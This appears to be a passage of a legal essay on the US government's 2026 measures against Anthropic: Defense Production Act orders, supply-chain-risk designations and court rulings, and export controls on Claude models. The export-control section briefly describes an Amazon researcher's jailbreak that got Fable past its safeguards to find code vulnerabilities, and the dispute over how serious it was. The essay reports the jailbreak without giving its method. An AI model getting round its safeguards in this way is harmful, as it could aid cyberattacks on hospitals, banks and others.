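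The government would then turn to the allocation power, which has broad language about "conditions". Rozenshtein thinks this breadth arguably favors the government, though he quotes Bullock's view that neither side has "a slam dunk". But Rozenshtein's analysis does not address Commerce's policy of using allocation orders only when supply is insufficient. The Pentagon complained about permitted uses, not a shortage of AI services. It could have argued that models suitable for classified work were scarce, but that argument weakened as other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms.

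The statute's breadth therefore helps the government less than it seems to while Commerce's current rules remain in force. Commerce could change those rules, but if it did so to win a dispute with one company, that company would have another ground for challenge. The outcome of such a dispute would be uncertain for both sides.

Even if the Pentagon had won, it might not have gotten what it wanted. Developers train models to refuse some requests and may run separate filters that block others, and removing a clause from a contract changes neither. Switching off a filter is harder to classify than retraining the model, because it changes how the service behaves without changing the weights. A court might compare it to changing a setting, particularly if the developer already adjusts its filters for other customers.

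### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been much harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the regulations let a supplier refuse an order for an item it does not supply. A developer might already have such a model for internal testing, but the regulations also let a supplier refuse to sell an item it makes only for its own use, unless it has filled orders for that item in the past two years.

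The government's textual argument starts with the Act's definition of "services", which includes work needed to develop a critical technology item and so arguably covers retraining. The government could add that Congress allowed it to compel anyone "capable" of performing a contract, and that Anthropic is plainly capable of retraining its own model. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both said that the government can require companies to accept contracts for things they do not ordinarily make.

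Baker rejects that view, arguing that Congress should have said so clearly if it had meant to go so far. The wording of section 101(a) supports him, because it allows compelled acceptance "for the purpose of assuring such priority". That suggests a power to stop suppliers from evading the priority system, rather than a general power to commission new products. Since *Loper Bright*, courts also owe no deference to the agencies' broader reading. Rozenshtein expects the major questions doctrine to hurt the government's case too, but this is less certain, because only three justices relied on the doctrine in the 2026 tariff case and Congress plainly authorized some compulsion in the Act.

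In 2015 and 2016, the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. It relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers. In one of the cases, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority that Congress had chosen not to give it. Rozenshtein treats the Apple dispute as the closest analogy, but acknowledges that the government would be in a stronger position under the Defense Production Act, which expressly authorizes compulsion. The dispute shows how a judge may react to an order to undo a product's own protections, but not how far Title I extends.

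A developer that already sells fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model for a customer) would struggle to argue that adapting a model to military vocabulary is a service it does not perform. It could more plausibly make that argument against an order to remove safeguards if it refuses that work to everyone. Such an order would also raise unsettled free-speech questions about forcing a company to change the values its model expresses.

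The Pentagon also could not easily obtain retraining in stages, by placing an acceptable order and then amending it. Under the regulations, a minor variation in design before production starts does not create a new order, but an amendment that significantly alters the supplier's production or delivery schedule does. The developer could then accept or refuse the new order. Title I also excludes contracts of employment, so the government could order a company to retrain a model but could not order its researchers to stay and do the work.

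## Excluding a developer from government business

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the government stopped buying from the company and tried to make other businesses stop too.

An agency can normally choose another supplier as long as it follows procurement law, but it needs specific authority to bar a company from competing for work or to keep that company's products out of what other contractors deliver. Two statutes give this authority on security grounds for certain purchases of information technology: 10 U.S.C. 3252, which only the Pentagon and the military departments can use, and 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers federal agencies generally. A finding under either statute is called a supply-chain-risk designation.

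### How the two statutes differ

Section 3252 began as part of the defense authorization act for 2011. Congress feared that suppliers could slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military networks, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

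| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | Heads of executive agencies |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
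| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus whether the exclusion covers one purchase or a class of purchases |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Before the decision, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Court review | Ordinary federal courts, with limits if the Pentagon formally withholds its reasons | A petition to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) within 60 days, and no other court |

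Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress and discuss the less intrusive measures it considered. Until December 2024, the section also required a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress replaced this with only a duty to consult, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. The Pentagon's regulations kept the older requirement, which later caused the department trouble in court.

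Neither statute lets an agency control a contractor's unrelated business. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude in an intelligence system it is building for the Pentagon, in manuals it writes for airlines, and in its payroll office. Section 3252 can apply to the intelligence system, because the section covers national security systems and technology bought for inclusion in them. Section 4713 can apply to subcontracts under which the excluded supplier helps perform work for the agency. Neither section covers the use of Claude in the airline manuals or the payroll office.

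### From a social media post to a formal finding

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It had granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance were in force throughout this period. On February 24, Hegseth threatened both to use the Defense Production Act and to designate the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei publicly refused his terms two days later.

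At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this covered business unrelated to military work, such as an aircraft maker's use of Anthropic's technology in its payroll office.

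The paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. He gave these grounds:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations.
- The Pentagon would depend on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.
- Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and wanted an approval role in operations.
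- The company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation.

Hegseth signed the section 3252 determination on March 3. He made another under section 4713 the same day, according to the court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received notice on March 4. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove the company's products from all department systems within 180 days.

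Civilian agencies had already acted on the president's post. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI service for the government, suspended Anthropic's models, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

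### Two lawsuits and opposite early results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. It challenged the section 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review such a designation, and challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media directives in the federal district court in San Francisco. It argued that the government had misread the statutes, ignored required procedures, denied it due process and retaliated against it for its speech.

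On March 26, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the directives and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation while it heard the case. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* in the Clearinghouse case database. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Anthropic therefore remained excluded from Pentagon contracts but could work with other agencies, and that defense contractors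 could use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

### The August judgment for Anthropic

On August 27, Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all its claims, ruling without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company, but argued that his post was not a final decision that a court could review. Lin disagreed, because the post took effect immediately, came from the head of the department, and had never been withdrawn.

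Lin then held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. She read the words "sabotage", "maliciously" and "subvert" as describing covert acts, which do not include openly insisting on contract terms. The government had also dropped much of its technical case. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivery, and the Pentagon tested each new version before use. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin answered that many defense technology suppliers could do the same.

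The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but he did not discuss them in his letters to Congress, and nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. The regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael. The Pentagon could fix that last fault by updating its regulations to match the 2024 amendment, but doing so would not resolve the problem of Lin's reading of the definition.

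On due process, Lin found that the government had given Anthropic no advance notice before damaging its reputation and its right to compete for federal work, and had shown no urgency that justified the lack of notice. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to notify the lidar maker Hesai before labelling it a Chinese military company.

Anthropic argued, citing the 1952 steel seizure case, that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that the company had not shown that the order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She blocked agencies from carrying out the order because it was retaliatory and denied due process, so her ruling does not prohibit every presidential order to avoid a supplier.

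### The September decision for the Pentagon

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the statute.

He gave three reasons. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude. Those restrictions had blocked requests from government users more than once. And a recent dispute over whether the contract permitted Claude's use in an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work as needed.

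The majority also rejected the due process claim, because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and the reasons for it, then let the company contest them. Section 4713 expressly allows delayed notice in urgent cases. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. After the August judgment, Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was likely to fight Lin's ruling as well. According to the latest public information, both decisions stand as of December 2026. The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts and subcontracts under section 4713, but it may not rely on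 the section 3252 designation or enforce the wider boycott. Other agencies may not carry out the president's directive.

### Can an open restriction be a supply-chain risk?

The government's simplest argument is that a buyer may choose its suppliers. Lin accepted this, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude through ordinary procurement, so its right to choose suppliers does not explain why it needed a designation.

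The government answered that ordinary procurement would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors supply. Lin pointed out that Michael never mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has barred. However, those rules exempt commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that an ordinary Claude subscription is one. The government therefore had a better reason to use a special statute than the memorandum suggested.

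Its second argument is that a supplier able to restrict a weapon or an intelligence tool in wartime is a danger, whatever the supplier's motives. The restrictions in Anthropic's contract created little such danger, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. Refusals trained into the model are more serious, because a commander who gets one during an operation has a problem even if the developer meant no harm.

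The evidence that this had happened to the military was thin. The best documented refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the one built for national security users. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The operational dispute began when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority considered many of the same events, but the majority gave far more weight to the Pentagon's prediction of what might go wrong.

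The different wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. Section 4713 covers "any person", so the government does not have to call an American company an adversary. "Manipulate" is also broader than "subvert". A developer that trains a model to refuse military requests is deliberately shaping how the product works, and a court can fairly easily describe that as manipulation.

Anthropic's best reply is that courts usually read general words at the end of a list in light of the specific words before them. Sabotage, malicious functions and data theft all involve a supplier working against its customer, usually in secret. If "manipulate" includes any design choice that limits what a product will do, the definition covers almost every frontier AI developer, since they train their models to refuse some requests. The trade group CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, objected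 in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

Anthropic has the better reading of section 3252, because "adversary" and "subvert" both imply hostile conduct. Section 4713 is a closer question. It requires a finding on less intrusive measures, which could limit the broad reading because the Pentagon can test a model for refusals before relying on it. This requirement will have little effect if courts accept a bare statement that no alternative exists.

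### Security decision or punishment for speech?

The First Amendment prohibits the government from punishing a company for protected speech, even by withholding business the company had no right to receive. Under the test Lin applied, Anthropic first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary speaker from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same action even if Anthropic had not spoken.

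Anthropic had unusually direct evidence of the government's motive. Hegseth's post accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum listed the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had increased. The timing also helped Anthropic. Its restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone in government recording a supply-chain concern, and the punishment came one day after Amodei's public statement.

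The government replied that it would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused its terms in silence. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have prevented the designation, and so that the refusal alone could not explain it. The government could answer that the refusal showed how Anthropic might train later models. That would be a reasonable concern about a supplier, but Michael's actions make it harder to believe that the government held it. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

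Courts sometimes give the government more latitude over its contractors' speech, under a balancing test named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that the test did not apply, because a government-wide ban and a boycott by private companies went far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under the test anyway.

The D.C. Circuit majority reached the opposite result on the section 4713 designation. It held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin had focused on different speech, the company's public criticism of the Pentagon's position in the dispute.

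The retaliation claim is strongest against the two social media directives, because a ban at agencies with no role in national security does little to protect military systems, and a boycott of the developer's unrelated business does even less. The claim is weaker against an exclusion limited to Pentagon work, because the department could have a genuine operational reason to avoid a model that might refuse orders. A designation is more likely to survive if the official gives notice first, limits it to the agency's own purchases, records which alternatives the agency tested, and does not cite the developer's public statements as a reason. A developer can help its case by tying its objections to what its model can do reliably and preserving any evidence that officials were still trying to buy the product.

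### What exclusion can and cannot achieve

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its direct agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Even if "multiple billions" meant only $2 billion, that agreement would account for about 5 percent of the loss. The rest would have to come from lost business with other agencies, contractors and companies worried about their own government work. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures.

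Most of the financial pressure therefore came from the parts of the campaign with the weakest legal basis. The exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld threatens a smaller amount, though the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not separate the two amounts or compare either with Anthropic's total revenue. The government cited April and June reports that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was protecting Anthropic at the time. But the injunction did not cover the section 4713 designation, which remained in force throughout, so losing Pentagon work alone evidently did not stop the company from growing.

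A developer that depended on military contracts would be in a much weaker position. Exclusion would make refusal more expensive, but it could not force the developer to retrain a model, remove a safeguard or delay a release. Once the government has excluded the developer, the developer also has less to gain by giving in.

When the government excludes a developer, it also loses access to the developer's product. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports, the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. In his post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months while the department found a replacement.

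## Using export controls to restrict access to a model

Anthropic could still sell its models to almost everyone else after it was excluded from Pentagon contracts. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and within hours American customers had lost access too.

Commerce's authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (50 U.S.C. 4801 and following), which BIS carries out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Act has no expiry date, and the president does not have to declare an emergency before using it.

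### What counts as an export

The Act applies to "items", which can be goods, software or technology. As Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the EAR define technology as information necessary for purposes such as developing or using an item they already cover. For example, a chip is a good, the program that tests it is software, and the know-how for manufacturing it is technology.

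Sending an item out of the United States is an export, whether it goes by ship or over the internet. The EAR also treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, and the term also includes companies incorporated abroad.

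Under 15 C.F.R. 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one in speech or writing. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, "theoretical or potential access" is not a release either, because it reveals nothing.

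Suppose an engineer in Seattle has written a program that needs a licence for export to India. Emailing it to Bangalore is an export. Showing the source code to an Indian colleague at the next desk is a deemed export, unless the colleague is a permanent resident. Section 734.13(a)(2) excludes object code, the compiled version that a computer runs, so giving the colleague only that version is not a deemed export. If the company lets the public download the program without restriction, section 734.7 generally takes it outside the EAR.

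### Lists, letters and penalties

BIS usually controls items through a public list, which gives each type of item an Export Control Classification Number. An exporter uses the number and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. The same entry applies to every company, and a company can read it before making a sale.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for specified exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public rulemaking, and can cover an item that is on no list. Competitors can still export similar items. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and the letters often come before a public rule.

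The penalties are far heavier than under the Defense Production Act, where a company risks a fine of $10,000. Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Without proving willfulness, Commerce can impose a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. It can also take away a company's right to export, which could cost a developer with customers around the world more than any fine.

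### The letter of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. According to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the government ordered it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Fable 5 was the public model, built on Mythos 5, a more capable cybersecurity system.

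Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its older models running. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) pointed out that Commerce had not ordered a general shutdown. According to Rozenshtein, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model.

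Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, showing that it contained a licence requirement. Anthropic could therefore, in principle, have applied for permission to serve particular foreign users. That was little help because, by Anthropic's account, hundreds of millions of people used the product.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The dispute began at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. A researcher there found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might let people use Fable for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

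David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, the company refused, and the government reluctantly used export controls as a last resort. He said Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

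Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to look for flaws in code. It had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find. The company argued that recalling a model over such a finding would set a standard that no frontier developer could meet.

Some later events support each account. Anthropic added safeguards against the Amazon technique before Fable returned, so there was evidently something to fix. But the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and if GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, blocking Fable did little to protect hospitals and banks.

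That difference in treatment led some observers to suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth strengthened the suspicion by saying the export order proved he was right to expel the company from his department. But Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A real security concern and hostility to Anthropic may both have played a part.

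The government and Anthropic were closer on principle. Earlier in June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a frontier model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) finds the government's case for acting quickly persuasive because officials can stop a possible export first and settle the technical argument afterwards. She thinks Anthropic's deeper objection is about process, since the company had no chance to answer evidence it had not seen.

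### How the restrictions ended

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos. He dropped the licence requirement for organizations named in an annex, which included major American companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable, the weaker model, remained unavailable. Allowing access to Mythos but not Fable makes sense for security, since Commerce could vet a short list of organizations but not the public.

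Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). In exchange, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Fable became available again on July 1. The licence requirement had lasted 18 days, and its withdrawal did not settle whether it had been lawful, which a company called Legion Legaltech had asked a federal court to decide on June 23.

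### Did the cited authorities fit?

Commerce cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22 and 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1) in the letter.

Section 744.22 covers military-intelligence uses and users connected with specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It lets BIS notify a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to such a use or user. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this section an odd basis for the June letter, because the letter covered every foreign national and identified no military-intelligence use of the models.

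The government could answer that a ban on Chinese users alone would achieve little, because a Chinese intelligence unit can pay someone in Portugal to open an account. Lutnick's reference to diversion fits this argument. But the argument supports checks on suspicious customers much better than it supports treating every Portuguese user as probably acting for the Chinese government. Just Security called the breadth of the order unprecedented, because earlier letters had dealt with particular buyers.

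Section 4817(b)(1) fits the method better. It allows interim controls on emerging technologies, such as informing a person that a licence is required. But it covers only technologies that the government has identified, through an interagency process, as essential to national security, and section 4817(a) requires that process to include public notice and comment. A developer that receives such a letter should ask when the government identified its model, or models like it, through that process.

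Even if both provisions applied, they would only let Commerce require licences for exports. Neither makes an activity an export. That depends on what the foreign person receives, and where:

| What the foreign person receives | Person is abroad | Person is in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The model weights | Export | Deemed export if weights are technology, but not if they are object code |
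| An answer containing controlled technology | Export | Deemed export |
| The ability to send prompts to the model | Not an export, on BIS's long-standing view of hosted software | Probably not a release |

### The weights

Commerce's legal authority is strongest over a model's weights. A developer that copies them to a data centre in Dublin has sent an item out of the country in the ordinary sense. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the actual technology.

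Whether export controls can restrict a foreign researcher's access to weights at the developer's own office depends on how a court classifies the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay says that giving someone access to them is probably a release of technology. A developer could argue that they resemble object code, because they are files of numbers that a machine runs and nobody can read as instructions. If a court agreed, the researcher could keep working with them in San Francisco, but sending them abroad would still be an export of software. The government could reply that weights are not a program, and that BIS classified them as technology in 2025. No court has settled the question.

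The Harvard Law Review essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on the exception for published software because Fable was widely available. This argument seems weak, because the public could buy answers from Fable but could not obtain the model and pass it on. The exception would protect a developer that had posted its model's weights for anyone to download.

A control on weights would also have left nearly all of Fable's users unaffected, because they never receive the weights. It would have restricted the developer's foreign staff, including, as Rozenshtein notes, some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If such controls became routine, American developers would find it very hard to recruit abroad.

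### The model's answers

Rozenshtein offers the government a different theory, in which the exported item is the model's output. Suppose a user in Lyon uses the jailbreak to obtain working code for breaking into a hospital's network. Although an output such as a pasta recipe is not technology under the EAR, this code could be if it contains information necessary to develop or use cyberattack tools that the EAR control. The user plainly receives the code, so it has been released.

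This theory supports a licence requirement for the attack code. To extend it to the recipe, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic could not separate the two requests, and that blocking everyone was therefore the only reliable precaution. The dispute over the jailbreak matters legally as well as politically, because the case for a blanket restriction on foreigners fails if Fable's filters stopped nearly all dangerous answers.

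Commerce did not make this argument in its letter. It imposed the requirement on the models themselves and did not say which controlled items their answers might help someone build. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that a model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so a foreigner with an account has at most potential access to them, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access was not a release.

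The exception for published material could matter here because it covers technology as well as software. The EAR do not control a model's explanation of a security flaw that is already described in a public database. Anthropic said only that the government knew of the flaws and that rival models could find them, but either can be true of a flaw that nobody has published.

### Remote use by people abroad

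A person in Lyon who uses Fable only accesses it remotely. For years, BIS told companies that similar arrangements were not exports. In 2009 and again in 2014, it advised that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. It took the same view of ordinary commercial software on American servers, as long as foreign users could not download it and did not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley describes these opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

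Even after *Loper Bright*, a court could give weight to that consistency, which here favors the developer. Commerce would have to explain why it had changed its position.

The House of Representatives seems to have shared BIS's reading. In mid-January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reasonably infers that the House saw a gap in existing law. But a bill passed by one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes write a power into law that an agency arguably already has.

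The government's best argument for treating use of a model as an export is that use allows distillation. A rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, which gives the new model some of the original's abilities without anyone stealing the weights. Government lawyers could quote Anthropic, which has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

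Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, takes systematic querying on a large scale. The risk of it would support a licence requirement for bulk users, or for named laboratories that a developer has caught distilling its model, but not for ordinary users abroad. Even then, the rival receives a large collection of answers rather than the original weights, and Commerce would still have to show that those answers were controlled technology.

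### Foreign nationals in the United States

The legal theory is weakest for someone like a French student using Fable in Boston. Nothing leaves the country, so Commerce has to show a deemed export, which requires that the student receive technology or source code. The student doesn't see the model's weights, source code or design.

Experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, though the work is slow and difficult. The EAR nonetheless let a company give object code to a foreign person in the United States without making a deemed export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if the chance of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make providing a chatbot account one. This comparison helps the developer only inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. For users overseas, BIS's opinions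 about hosted software give the developer a better argument.

Commerce could amend its regulations, but the statute would limit the changes. In 50 U.S.C. 4801(3), Congress defined "export" to include releasing or transferring "technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States. The word "includes" leaves some room for other kinds of export, but because Congress chose such specific words, a court would probably hesitate to let Commerce treat ordinary use of a product as an export.

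The government's remaining option is the theory that export controls apply to a model's answers, whether the user is the student in Boston or the one in Lyon. The theory covers attack code but not answers to the student's essay questions.

### From model weights to rented chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to control models through a public rule before it sent the June letter. In the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule limited worldwide exports of advanced chips and created a new list entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The "E" marks an entry for technology.

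On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime. It formally rescinded the rule 18 months later. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the government's chief auditor to examine whether the announcement was itself a rule.

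Because of the delay, entry 4E091 was still in the regulations during the Fable dispute in June 2026, though it was not being enforced. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the list as unavailable to Commerce at that point because BIS had abandoned the rule. Commerce could have tried to revive the entry, but that would have meant reversing its own public promise. Even then, the entry would have covered the model's weights and not restricted remote users.

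In October 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk memorandum on Anthropic, vowed to use executive tools, including export controls, against AI companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Michael does not issue export licences, and the provisions that Commerce cited in June concern the risks of an export, which do not depend on whether a company cooperates with officials. If Commerce sent another letter soon after a developer had refused a Pentagon request, Michael's vow would help the developer argue that the stated reason was a pretext. The threat could still work, because a letter takes effect within hours and a developer may lose weeks of sales before anyone tests its legality.

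BIS then issued a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19, 2026, without advance notice or public comment. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and deleted entry 4E091, so model weights no longer have their own entry on the control list. BIS can still send an "is informed" letter about unpublished weights, but the developer can now point out that the agency removed the entry that classed them as technology.

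The new section 744.24 deals with companies that cannot buy advanced chips and rent them in other countries instead. It requires a licence to export, reexport or transfer such chips when the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

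The threshold is a score of 12 million for a single data centre or a group of linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits scores 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which BIS's 2024 draft would have required reports on a training run, so the rule covers projects far smaller than training a frontier model.

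### What the November rule says about remote access

Under the November rule, a company needs a licence to ship the chip, and its customers' remote use is a reason for BIS to refuse one. BIS did not declare that using a chip over the internet is itself an export. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register had similarly made screening against unauthorized remote access a condition of certain chip exports to China.

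The November rule goes further for hardware that is already overseas. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 chips to serve local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Although the chips have not moved, the EAR count a change in an item's end use within a foreign country as an in-country transfer, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires the owner or operator to get a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

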